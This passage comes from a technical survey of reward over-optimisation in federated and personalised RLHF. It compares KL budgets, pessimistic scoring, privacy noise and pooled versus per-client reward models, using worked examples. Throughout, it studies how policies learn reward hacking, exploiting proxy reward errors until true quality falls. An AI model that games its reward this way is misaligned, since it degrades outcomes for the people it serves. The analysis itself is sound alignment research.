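Wu and colleagues built two federated benchmarks that give a sense of how much data each client might hold. One uses SHP, a collection of Reddit questions and answers in which the preferred answer is the one with more likes. It splits 260,814 comparisons among 200 artificial clients, with between 260 and 4,393 each. The clients have different mixtures of 18 subject areas, so they differ in topic but not in who judged the answers. The other uses 92,858 comparisons of summaries from the TL;DR dataset and treats each of the 53 human workers as a client, with between 1 and 12,985 comparisons each.

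If we assume that p = 1, ignore the constants, and place each dataset's turning point at log M nats, the attainable gain is proportional to √log M. The last column below combines this with Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curve to estimate how much of its own peak gain a client would keep if it used the pool's KL budget. No experiment has tested that combination.

| Dataset | Comparisons | log M | Attainable gain, relative to pool | Share of own peak kept at the pool's budget |
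|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, pool | 260,814 | 12.5 | 100% | 100% |
| SHP, largest client | 4,393 | 8.4 | 82% | 95% |
| SHP, average client | 1,304 | 7.2 | 76% | 90% |
| SHP, smallest client | 260 | 5.6 | 67% | 75% |
| TL;DR, pool | 92,858 | 11.4 | 100% | 100% |
| TL;DR, largest client | 12,985 | 9.5 | 91% | 99% |
| TL;DR, average client | 1,752 | 7.5 | 81% | 94% |
| TL;DR, smallest client | 1 | 0 | 0% | – |

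The smallest SHP client has a thousandth of the pool's data but could still reach two thirds of the pool's gain. This assumes that all clients in the pool have the same gold reward. Where they disagree, pooling their data also loses some of the gain.

If the smallest client adopts the pool's budget of 12.5 nats, it optimises to more than twice its own turning point of 5.6 nats. It then keeps about 75% of its peak gain, which is about half of what the pool attains. The largest client overshoots its turning point by four nats but loses very little, because the curve is fairly flat near its peak.

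These figures are probably too favourable to small clients. With p = 0.1, the pool's turning point moves to 10.2 nats and the smallest client's to 3.3. The smallest client's attainable gain is 57% of the pool's, and at the pool's budget it would keep only 41% of its peak. By the same calculation, with p = 0.01 it would be worse off than before any optimisation. Nobody has measured p for a real reward model.

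These estimates also drop the constant a from the fitted curve, a + b√log M, which assumes that the gain reaches zero only at a single comparison. If it reached zero at 100 comparisons instead, a figure chosen only for illustration, the largest SHP client could attain 54% of the pool's gain and the smallest 15%. The smallest client's 260 comparisons are also below the fitted range, which starts at 600, and the average client's 1,304 are fewer than the 2,000 or so at which Gao and colleagues' reward models began to beat chance. The slow decline in gain is therefore credible for clients with several thousand comparisons, but it is an extrapolation for those with a few hundred, whose loss could be severe.

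### A KL budget for each client

Under the law, if each turning point lies at log(pM), the gap between the pool's turning point and a client's is log(pM_pool) − log(pM_client) = log(M_pool/M_client), which does not depend on p. A client with a tenth of the pool's data should stop 2.3 nats earlier, and one with a thousandth should stop 6.9 nats earlier. A developer could find the turning point for one large dataset by experiment and subtract the gap to set each other client's budget. The rule breaks down when pM is close to one. It also assumes that turning points follow log M with a coefficient of one, which the fits did not test.

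Under best-of-N, a budget of K nats corresponds to roughly e^(K+1) samples, so the number of samples should be roughly proportional to the number of comparisons. In reinforcement learning, developers usually set the strength λ of the KL penalty instead of the divergence itself, and the same λ can produce very different divergences for two clients. If a reward model's scores on the initial policy's answers are Gaussian with standard deviation v, the optimal policy under the penalty has a KL divergence of v²/(2λ²) nats from the initial policy, so doubling v quadruples the divergence. To reach a budget K, λ should be v/√(2K). With v = 1, that is about 0.30 for the smallest SHP client and 0.20 for the pool. PPO reaches a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar gain, so its budget needs separate calibration.

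A common target score would not replace separate budgets, because clients differ in the highest score they can reach without reward hacking. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that text prompts for image generation differ in the highest reward their images can attain. They argue that pushing all prompts towards one target leads to reward hacking on some. Their evidence concerns prompts, not clients, so it is only an analogy.

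A client can also look for its turning point directly. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied best-of-N and two softer variants. One picks among the N answers at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, and the other draws the number of samples at random. They proved that the gold reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases, so it may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. A client can therefore raise N until the gold reward drops and then stop.

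The theorem is stated too broadly, because it covers any bounded gold reward. Suppose the gold reward is high for answers with middling proxy scores, low for those with good scores, and high again for a few near the top. As N grows, the average gold reward from best-of-N then peaks, dips and peaks again, and a client that stopped at the first drop would miss the second peak. The conclusion is safe if the gold reward, plotted against the proxy reward, rises and then falls only once. Averaging over many prompts makes smooth behaviour more likely.

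The tuning algorithm HedgeTune needs gold rewards as well as proxy rewards for a sample of answers, so a client must collect new human judgements. The clients that most need an early stop have the fewest people or hours to do this. The log M rule is useful mainly as a starting guess that needs no labels.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives error bounds that separate the effects of prompts, sampled answers and preference labels. In bounds of this kind, the error from having few labels remains however many answers a small client samples.

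### Scoring uncertain answers pessimistically

A KL budget restrains the whole policy equally, however uncertain the reward model's scores are. Pessimistic scoring instead lowers the reward for answers whose scores are uncertain, so the policy gains little from an unfamiliar answer with a high but unreliable score. To do this, a client needs a measure of uncertainty, such as the disagreement between several reward models trained on its data.

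The usual Bayesian way to account for uncertainty in the reward raises the scores of uncertain answers. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) treats the reward of an answer as a random variable and replaces it with a single score for KL-penalised training. Averaging over the uncertainty gives the score λ log E[e^(r/λ)]. If r is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation u, this equals m + u²/(2λ). With λ = 0.5, an answer with a standard deviation of one point gets a bonus of one point. A small client's reward model is uncertain about more answers than a pooled one, so the bonus would push the client's policy towards the answers whose rewards are least certain. A pessimistic score instead subtracts a term for uncertainty.

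Pessimism cannot make up for a poor reward model entirely. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a lower limit on the regret, which is the gap in gold reward between the answers a method produces and those of a better policy. Let τ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on answers from the starting policy. Let C measure coverage: the average, over the better policy's answers, of how many times more likely that policy makes them than the starting policy does. For any method that only samples and scores answers, there are cases in which the regret is at least

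¼ · τ · √C.

With τ = 0.35 and C = 16, the floor is 0.35. Doubling a client's reward error doubles the floor, whatever method the client uses. Best-of-N can come close to it if N is well chosen and strict coverage conditions hold, but it gets worse once N is too large.

Huang and colleagues designed an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, that reaches the floor up to a constant and does not deteriorate as N grows. It samples N answers, scores them, and finds a threshold. Answers below the threshold get zero weight, and the others get a weight proportional to how far they exceed it. It then accepts an answer with a probability proportional to its weight. Because these weights grow linearly with the score, one freak score is less able to dominate the rest than under a KL penalty, where weights grow exponentially. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N with a weak reward model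 first raised accuracy and then lowered it, while accuracy with InferenceTimePessimism levelled off.

The strength of this regularisation must still suit the client. In theory, the best strength is proportional to τ/√C, so a less accurate reward model needs stronger regularisation. Estimating τ also requires gold scores.

### Noise added for privacy

Clients who keep their comparison data local for privacy may also want to hide it from people who see the policy's answers. Differential privacy formally limits how much those answers can reveal about any one person's data. A method is ε-differentially private if changing one person's data multiplies the probability of any output by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Methods usually achieve this by adding random noise. The noise is likely to make the answers worse, but *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026)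 shows that it can also limit how far best-of-N exploits errors in the reward model.

PrivBoN samples n answers, adds Gumbel noise with scale b = 2s/ε to each score, and returns the answer with the highest noisy score. Here s is the most that one person's data can change any score. This is the same as picking one of the n answers at random with probabilities proportional to e^(score/b). As n grows, the resulting policy approaches π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/b), up to normalisation. This is the best policy for the KL-penalised objective with λ = b, so the noise acts as a KL penalty. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) covers the converse, that sampling from a KL-regularised policy already provides some privacy.

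The main theorem bounds the regret, up to constants, by

bC + τ²/b + τ√C,

plus a term that shrinks as n grows. The bC term is the cost of ignoring useful differences in score, and τ²/b is the cost of exploiting errors. They balance at b = τ/√C, where the total is within a constant factor of Huang and colleagues' floor. Privacy requires b to be at least 2s/ε, so it costs nothing extra if ε is at least 2s√C/τ. In an example of theirs, τ = 0.35, s = 0.1 and C = 2, and the threshold is about 0.8. "Free" needs careful reading. If ε is far above the threshold, the noise that privacy requires is too weak to control over-optimisation, and the client should add more, up to τ/√C.

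In plain best-of-N, the average reward error in the chosen answer can keep growing with n, in proportion to τ√log n. With noise, it approaches τ²/b. In the example, with b at its best value of about 0.25, this limit is 0.49, whereas the largest of 1,000 independent errors would average 1.13.

Both results assume that reward errors on the starting policy's answers are Gaussian, and the calculation of τ²/b also assumes that they are independent of the gold reward. Under those conditions, even plain best-of-N would not choose worse and worse answers, for the reason explained earlier using the Gaussian model of selection. The cap therefore limits how much the proxy reward overstates the gain, but does not prove that noise prevents the gold reward from falling. For other kinds of error, Jain and colleagues give only a weaker bound, under which the harm from exploited errors can grow exponentially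 as the noise shrinks.

The theorem also requires a known s and very many candidates. The researchers say that with rewards between 0 and 5 and b = 1, the predicted rate applies only from about 10,000 samples. At b = 0.25, the exponential factor in the condition is around two billion. Their second method, PrivITP, avoids this requirement by combining private noise with Huang and colleagues' rejection sampling. It also lets a client set the privacy noise and the regularisation separately.

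That separation matters for small clients because each comparison has more influence on a reward model trained on only a few. Suppose s is 0.5 instead of 0.1, with the rest of the example unchanged. At ε = 1, privacy then requires b = 1, about four times the best value. The client would be safe from over-optimisation but would lose much of the useful signal.

The experiments support the claim that noise can stop a fall more strongly than the theorem does. Jain and colleagues combined four existing reward models with three sets of test questions, using correct answers as the gold standard, and took 4,096 samples per question from a small language model. Plain best-of-N ended below the starting policy's accuracy in four of the twelve combinations, by as much as 12.7%. PrivBoN ended above it in all twelve, but plain best-of-N beat PrivBoN in seven, mostly with the stronger reward models. Compared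 with plain best-of-N, adding noise lowered accuracy a little when the reward model was good and prevented large losses when it was bad. None of the reward models came from a single client's preferences, so the experiments don't show how often a small client would need this protection.

PrivBoN adds noise when it selects an answer, after the reward model has been trained. This hides a client's comparisons from someone who sees only the chosen answers. The reward model's weights and exact scores don't contain this noise, so a client that uploads either to a server needs separate protection during training.

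## Pooled, separate and partly shared reward models when clients disagree

When clients' preferences conflict, a pooled reward model learns a compromise that is the wrong target for many of them, however much data it is trained on. This is the main reason to expect less over-optimisation with local reward models.

### What a pooled model learns from conflicting preferences

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. If a server pools comparisons without recording which client each one came from, the client's identity is hidden context. The paper's example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for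 low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to give such information a lower score, which benefits most users slightly but does much greater harm to the students who need the grant.

The researchers proved that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats an answer picked at random from all the alternatives, counting a comparison against itself as half a win. This is because the best fit matches each answer's total predicted wins to its total actual wins. Predicted wins rise with the score, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

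A numerical example from their proofs shows how this can go wrong. There are three possible answers and, in effect, three groups of clients:

| Clients | Share | Gold reward of A | Gold reward of B | Gold reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Group 2 | 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Group 3 | 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 60%, and B beats C in 90%. The Borda counts are (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 ≈ 0.57 for A, (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.60 for B and (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.33 for C. The pooled reward model scores B highest, although a majority prefers A to B and A's average gold reward is more than twice B's.

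The same numbers produce over-optimisation. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives scores of about 1.17 for B, 1.03 for A and 0 for C. Suppose the starting policy gives each answer equally often, and a developer trains it on these scores with a weaker and weaker KL penalty. Group 1's gold reward starts at 5.0 and rises to about 5.8 at 0.23 nats of KL divergence, as the policy drops C. It then falls as the policy shifts from A to B, returns to its starting value at 0.50 nats, and ends at 3.0. The average over all clients rises from 3.6 to about 4.1, then falls to 2.8. The calculation assumes unlimited data, so the reward model has no statistical error and the whole fall comes from disagreement between clients. If each group had a policy trained on its own correct ranking, the groups would end at 10, 3 and 2, an average of 7.1 over all clients.

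Under Borda count, an answer's rank also depends on which other answers are in the comparisons. Without C, the pooled model would score A above B. Clients can also gain by misreporting their preferences, an incentive that a client training only its own reward model doesn't have. If group 1 falsely said that it preferred C to B, the Borda counts would become 0.57 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.53 for C, and group 1 would get its favourite, A.

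Pooling does less damage when disagreement is unsystematic. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the pooled model ranks answers by their average gold reward if clients' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Some clients will still disagree with that ranking, but a developer who wanted the best average would choose it.

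In general, comparisons alone do not determine the average gold reward. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to every client. In one population, answer B is worth 3 to half the clients and −1 to the rest, so B is better on average. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so A is better on average. If every client picks the answer they prefer, half pick B in both populations and the data are identical. Any method that uses only the comparisons must therefore rank the answers wrongly in at least one population.

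### A test with two objectives

Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured the effect of pooling on a public dataset where people judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The two objectives can stand in for two clients. Reward models trained on the original combined data could use the prompt to distinguish the objectives, because the harmlessness half consisted mostly of prompts written to provoke harmful answers. To remove this clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. In practice, such clues can help a pooled reward model partly serve both clients, for example when a hospital's prompts look different from a software company's.

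They then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful answer.

| Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A client that cared only about harmlessness would do far better with its own reward model than with the pooled one. The helpfulness-only model is evidence for pooling, because it gives no protection against a kind of failure that its training labels ignored. A client with narrow feedback could have the same problem, and other clients' data would have reduced it. The team tested only how the models ranked existing answers and did not train a policy on any of these scores.

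Their remedy, distributional preference learning, keeps one pooled model but has it predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range means that people judge the answer differently. In one version, ranking answers by the low end of the range (its 1st percentile) reduced how often the model preferred harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This resembles the pessimistic scoring of uncertain answers, except that it penalises disagreement between people. The range would stay wide even with unlimited data, so its width can't show whether a small client has enough comparisons.

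### When a minority's preferences lose out

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, give a general lower limit on how badly a pooled reward model must serve a group. As data accumulate, the pooled model's predictions approach the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. Write η for a group's share and ε for how distinctive its preferences are. With only two groups, ε is the total variation distance between their preferences, which is 0 if they always choose alike and 1 if they always choose differently. For reward models that are linear in a set of features, the distance between the pooled model's parameters and the group's own is at least

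ε(1 − η) / 4D,

where D limits the size of the features. The number of comparisons does not appear, so more data cannot close the gap. If two groups supply 80% and 20% of the data, the limit is four times as high for the smaller one.

The paper's main theorem turns this into a lower bound on the alignment gap. For each group, the gap is the difference between the best policy for that group and the policy trained on the pooled reward, measured by the group's own gold reward after the KL penalty. The bound is proportional to ε(1 − η)/λ², where λ is the strength of the KL penalty, so it grows as the penalty weakens and optimisation gets stronger. The proof sketch squares the difference between the rewards, which would suggest ε²(1 − η)² instead of ε(1 − η), but either version gives a positive gap for any distinctive group. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result because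 one reward model cannot give every group its best policy. The theorem does not show that any group's gold reward falls during training, since a group can gain from training and still gain less than it could have.

Their experiments come closer to showing a fall. GPT-4 played the part of users from two groups with different preferences, and the team varied how many users came from each. They measured the pooled reward model's accuracy separately for the two groups:

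| Majority : minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Average, weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

The last column, computed here from the other two, is almost the same at 10:1 as at 1:1. A developer who tested the 10:1 reward model on a representative sample of users would see no problem, even though the model disagreed with the minority more often than it agreed.

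Accuracy below 50% is worse than guessing at random. If the proxy and gold rewards are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, the proxy picks the better of two random answers with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. The minority's accuracy of 42% then corresponds to a correlation of about −0.25, and the majority's 71.6% to about 0.63. Under the same assumption, choosing the best of 64 answers by proxy reward would raise the majority's gold reward by about 1.5 standard deviations and lower the minority's by about 0.6. The minority's turning point is at zero, so any optimisation against this proxy lowers its gold reward.

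The team also trained policies with PPO on the pooled reward and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the starting chat model, Tulu2-7B. With a 10:1 ratio, the minority's win rate was between 45% and 46% in all three pairs of groups, while the majority's was between 54% and 56%. A win rate below 50% means that training made the answers worse for that group. The test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Each result is therefore weak evidence alone, but the three are consistent with one another and with the reward model's accuracy. The team reported results only for the finished policies, so it is unclear whether the minority's gold reward rose before it fell.

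Their alternative fits one reward model per group without using group labels. It assigns each user to the reward model that best explains that user's choices, refits each model to its assigned users, and repeats. After four rounds, all users were in the right group. PPO then repeatedly improves the policy for whichever group currently has the lowest score. With a pooled reward model trained on equal numbers from both groups, the groups that had been minorities had win rates of 52.0%, 54.0% and 52.6%. Their alternative raised these to 60.0%, 56.0% and 55.6%. These gains are probably the fairest measure of what separate reward models added, because the comparison with the 10:1 policies also changes the mix of users.

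Real annotators may disagree much less neatly than simulated ones. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) split 21 workers into two clusters and trained a reward model for each. The cluster models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of held-out choices, compared with 52.1% for the pooled model. Splitting the data barely improved accuracy, and all three models are so close to chance that the experiment can't show much about disagreement.

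### Two opposed claims about reward hacking

The work so far concerns which answers a pooled model ranks highest. Two papers from 2026 make direct but opposing claims about reward hacking.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that pooled reward models are especially vulnerable to reward hacking because averaging inconsistent preferences creates spurious patterns in the reward that a policy learns to exploit. Her position paper supports this claim with argument rather than an experiment. For reward hacking in general, she cites the survey by Wang and colleagues and the over-optimisation experiments by Gao and colleagues. The survey explains how strong optimisation can exploit small errors in any proxy, whether or not people disagreed. Gao and colleagues took all their labels from a single gold model, so their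 data contained no disagreement.

The earlier example, in which half of the clients prefer a formal tone and half a casual one, supports part of the argument. Suppose each local reward model gives its client's preferred tone a weight of 1 and mistakenly gives length a weight of 0.2. In the pooled model, the two tone weights cancel, leaving only the mistaken weight on length. If tone and length are independent Gaussian features of the answers, a KL budget of K nats lets the policy move a total of √(2K) standard deviations in the direction of the reward's weights. With 8 nats, that is 4 standard deviations. Training against the local model would make answers longer by about 0.8 standard deviations, and training against the pooled model would make them longer by the full 4.

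The error about length in this example existed before averaging, but averaging left the policy nothing else to optimise. The result also depends on whether the developer fixes the penalty strength or the KL divergence. With a fixed penalty strength λ, each feature shifts by its weight divided by λ, so answers grow by 0.2/λ standard deviations under either reward model. Gârbacea's concern therefore applies most clearly to best-of-N, where N fixes the KL divergence, and to training that stops at a set divergence.

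Unanimous preferences produce a large difference in a pooled model's scores and an even split produces almost none, so her further claim that the model can't distinguish the two is too strong. General indifference also produces nearly equal scores, so a pooled model can't distinguish it from an even split, even though the choice matters greatly to everyone when clients are split.

*One Adapts to Any* makes the opposite claim, which concerns scarce and narrow personal feedback. This is also an argument, made in the paper's discussion of ethics and privacy. The researchers tested how well their method, Meta Reward Modeling, predicted choices, and state that they did not train policies.

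Two findings indirectly support their view. The attainable gain shrinks slowly as the number of comparisons falls, and the helpfulness-only model above had a serious blind spot. But neither paper trains policies on pooled and local reward models from the same clients and measures which policy's gold reward falls sooner. Both mechanisms are plausible and can operate together. For example, if a client has unusual preferences and little data, the pooled model is a poor target for it and its own model is a noisy one.

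### When a local model overtakes a pooled one

The Gaussian model of selection gives a rough idea of how these two problems trade off. Suppose that a share s of the variance in a client's gold reward is common to all clients and the rest is peculiar to that client. A perfect pooled model learns the common part exactly and nothing else, so its correlation with the client's gold reward is √s. A local model aims at the right target but with noise. If the noise variance is c/n times the variance of the gold reward, where n is the client's number of comparisons, the local model's correlation is

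1 / √(1 + c/n).

The constant c is the number of comparisons at which noise and signal are equally large. Setting the two correlations equal gives 1 + c/n = 1/s, so the models tie at

n = cs / (1 − s).

With c = 500, the results are:

| Common share s | Pooled correlation | Pooled gain, best of 64 | Comparisons at which the local model ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.65 | 500 |
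| 0.8 | 0.89 | 2.09 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 2.22 | 4,500 |

A client should prefer its own reward model only if it has more comparisons than the number in the last column. In the federated benchmark built from Reddit answers, the average client has 1,304 comparisons, the largest has 4,393 and the smallest has 260. At s = 0.8, the average client would do better with the pooled model and the largest with its own. At s = 0.5, the average client would also do better with its own model, but the smallest would still do better with the pooled one.

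The value of 500 is an illustrative assumption. Doubling c doubles every threshold, and c could be much larger for clients that train a reward model on their own data alone, because Gao and colleagues' reward models barely beat chance with 2,000 comparisons. c could be much smaller if the client starts from an existing reward model and adjusts only a few numbers. The share s would also need measuring for each client, and it cannot describe a client who dislikes what most others like, such as the minority with 42% accuracy. For that client the pooled correlation is negative, so a local model with any positive correlation does better than the pooled one.

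The calculation compares gains at a fixed amount of selection. It cannot predict turning points, because the model behind it has none. In practice, the pooled reward model has usually learned from a wider variety of answers, so its scores may stay reliable further from the starting policy. A client could then gain more from its local reward model at 3 nats but more from the pooled one at 10. A smaller KL budget limits the harm from a wrong target, but as Wang and colleagues point out, it cannot fix an unreliable reward.

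When clients agree about which answers are better, sharing data has no such drawback. Simulations in *Black-Box Test-Time Personalization* (2026) compared users who learned together with users who learned separately. Users in each group ranked the answers the same way but differed in how strongly they reacted. Learning together reduced the group's total regret (the reward it lost by not choosing the best answers) in every setting, and the reduction grew as group size increased from 2 to 16 users. The researchers told the system which users belonged together, but a real server would have to infer this.

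### Sharing part of the reward model

A client doesn't have to choose between the two. A partly shared reward model learns the common part of the reward from everyone and uses the client's own comparisons only for what remains. In the Gaussian model, if the common part is known exactly, the best combination has a squared correlation of

s + (1 − s)² / (1 − s + c/n),

which is at least as high as either alternative alone. At the number of comparisons where the pooled and local models tie, it simplifies to 2s/(1 + s). For s = 0.5, that raises the correlation from 0.71 to 0.82, and for s = 0.8 from 0.89 to 0.94. Very small clients gain much less. With s = 0.8 and 260 comparisons, the correlation is 0.90, hardly better than with the pooled model.

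Meta Reward Modeling is one way to build such a model. It writes the reward of client i as a weighted sum,

r_i(x, y) = w_i1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_iK φ_K(x, y),

where the base reward functions φ_1 to φ_K are the same for every client and the weights w_i are the client's own. The inputs to the base functions are embeddings, lists of numbers with which an existing reward model called Skywork-Reward represents a prompt and its answer. Training goes as follows:

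1. Choose a few clients and split each one's comparisons, with 10% for adapting the weights and 90% for checking the result.
2. Start every client from the same initial weights, w_0, and take one gradient step on the adapting set. This inner loop gives each client personal weights.
3. Measure how badly those weights predict the client's choices in the checking set. This is the client's loss.
4. Change w_0 and the base functions so that clients' losses after adaptation get smaller. This is the outer loop.
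5. Repeat with other clients.

In meta-learning, the outer loop searches for starting weights w_0 from which one small step already helps a client, rather than weights that suit the average client without further training. A new client starts from w_0, takes one or a few steps on its own comparisons, and stores the resulting weights.

Averaging the losses in step 4 would favour clients who are easy to predict. The method therefore multiplies each client's loss L by σ((L − τ)/γ), where τ is roughly the median loss in the batch and γ = 0.5. A client with a loss half a point above τ gets a weight of 0.73, and a client with a loss half a point below τ gets 0.27. Emphasising only the hardest tenth of clients worked worse, even for the hardest clients.

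The researchers tested the method on two datasets. PRISM contains conversations from 1,287 users, about six per user. TL;DR contains comparisons of summaries, and the researchers used data from 40 of its workers, limiting each one's training data to 100 or 150 comparisons. They left half of the users in each dataset out of training. The table gives the percentage of these new users' held-out choices that each reward model predicted correctly after adapting to a little of their own data.

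| Reward model | PRISM | TL;DR, 100 per training user | TL;DR, 150 per training user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 64.2 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Low-rank (LoRe) | 63.1 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| Latent variable (VPL) | 64.0 | 67.7 | 67.9 |
| Prototypes (PAL) | 61.4 | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer embeddings | 65.2 | 69.6 | 69.8 |

Meta Reward Modeling was the most accurate throughout, but by small margins. The fairest comparison uses the original embeddings, as most of the other methods did. With those embeddings, Meta Reward Modeling beat the pooled model by 0.7 percentage points on PRISM and by 1.2 to 1.3 on TL;DR. The other personal models did no better than the pooled one on PRISM, where users supplied the least data.

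Removing meta-learning alone lowered accuracy for new PRISM users from 64.9% to 63.1%, below the pooled model. With this little data, personal weights helped only when they started from values learned from other people. Replacing only the base functions with a single network lowered accuracy to 63.8%, and removing only the extra emphasis on hard clients lowered it to 64.5%.

Accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new users was 37.9%, but chance could account for most of this low score. If every user had ten test comparisons and the model was 65% accurate for each user, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 38%. A client needs many more held-out comparisons before a low score shows that its reward model tends to prefer the responses the client rejects.

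Two base functions were enough, and adding more made little difference. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged, so a single number, the balance between the two functions, describes a client's preferences. Fitting only one number makes it hard to overfit a few comparisons, but the model can't learn a preference that no mixture of the two functions expresses, even from thousands of examples.

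### Low-rank, prototype and latent-variable models

The other personal models in the table also share most of their parameters, but they represent the client differently.

LoRe is called low-rank because a table of every client's reward for every answer could be rebuilt by combining a few base columns. Like Meta Reward Modeling, it gives each client weights on shared base functions, but it learns those weights separately for each client. Learning them separately may explain why LoRe trailed the pooled model on PRISM but beat it on TL;DR, which had more data per person.

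Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed *PAL* to use what people have in common while still fitting each person. It represents a client as a mixture of a fixed set of typical preferences, or prototypes. This suits clients who fall into a few clear types, but works less well for a client unlike any of them.

VPL, a latent-variable model, uses a shared network to summarise some of a client's past choices as a short list of numbers, the latent variable, which the reward model takes as an extra input. Because no weights are trained separately for each client, new clients need no training and the number of parameters stays the same however many join. However, the summary is only as good as the choices it is based on, and the shared network can make the same mistake for every client. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*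 combines the two ideas by treating a client's weights on shared base functions as uncertain, which in principle allows more cautious training for clients with little data.

Disagreement between clients makes pooled reward models less accurate, but partly shared models need some of it to learn their shared part. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studied rewards made of shared features and a set of weights for each user. He proved that a simple learner's total regret stays bounded, however long it runs, if users' weights are diverse enough to cover every direction in which an error in the shared features could change the best answer. Without this diversity, regret keeps growing at least logarithmically for a broad class of learners. If no client cares about tone, for example, their choices provide no information about how well the shared features represent it, and any error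 could matter once a client does care. The theorem assumes that the shared structure is correct and that each user's best answer is clearly better than the second best.

### From better predictions to better policies

All the accuracy figures for personal reward models come from comparisons that people had already made. Liu and colleagues stress that accuracy on these comparisons does not guarantee good answers after training.

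Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether more accurate personal reward models led to better-personalised outputs. They used reward-guided decoding, in which the reward model steers the language model as it writes. A reward model's accuracy was only weakly related to the accuracy of the policy it guided, with rank correlations (Kendall's τ) between 0.08 and 0.31. Some reward models differed by 20 percentage points in accuracy and still produced policies that performed almost identically. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, putting relevant examples of the user's preferences in the prompt beat the best personal reward model. An improvement of about one percentage point in reward accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a client's answers will get better, and even weaker evidence of when they will start to get worse.

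Some evidence suggests that weighting reward functions to suit each person can improve a trained policy. In *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), researchers started with 29 reward functions for summaries and used 500 items of feedback to infer how much each of two simulated personas, Ward and ED, cared about each function. They then used these weights to train a policy for each persona by reinforcement learning on 1,600 prompts. A judge simulating each persona preferred that persona's policy to one trained with equal weights in 98% of decided comparisons for Ward and 85% for ED. Each judge also preferred its own persona's policy to the other's at least 98% of the time.

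Personalising only the weights produced these large gains over a common reward. But the study compared finished policies, so it can't show whether the gold reward had peaked earlier in training. Merging existing models using the inferred weights, which takes less compute than retraining, did about as well. The retrained policies won 59% and 49% of decided comparisons against the merged models, and both confidence intervals included 50%. For these personas, most of the benefit seems to have come from finding the right weights, and further optimisation against them added little that the judges could detect.

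### Errors in the shared part

Sharing protects small clients from the noise in their own data, but it also spreads mistakes. Suppose one base function scores long, repetitive answers two points too high. Every client's reward for such answers is too high by twice its weight on that function. All clients who give the function a positive weight overrate these answers, so comparing their scores would not reveal the mistake.

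A client can reduce its weight on the faulty function, but only if its comparisons include the kind of answer that reveals the fault. Those answers may not appear until training produces them. Reducing the weight also discards whatever the function got right. With two base functions, a client that reduced its weight on one because of its error about length might lose most of the reward model's ability to score clarity.

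Meta Reward Modeling gives more weight to hard clients, which adds another source of error. A client can have a high loss because its preferences are unusual or because its answers are careless, and the loss alone does not distinguish the two. Careless feedback therefore gets extra influence over the base functions that the other clients rely on.

Gârbacea recommends what she calls bounded personalisation, in which tone, format and level of detail vary between users while factual accuracy and safety follow common standards. In a partly shared reward model, these standards would naturally belong in the shared part, where they can draw on the most data. However, a single undetected error in them would then reach every client.

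## Combining many clients' reward models into one training signal

When clients keep separate reward models but train one policy together, the server combines their scores for each answer into a single reward. An answer that exploits an error in one model gains little unless the other models also score it highly. This protection is weaker when the reward models make the same mistakes. It can also do harm when a low score reflects a client's real preference.

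### Why several reward models are harder to exploit

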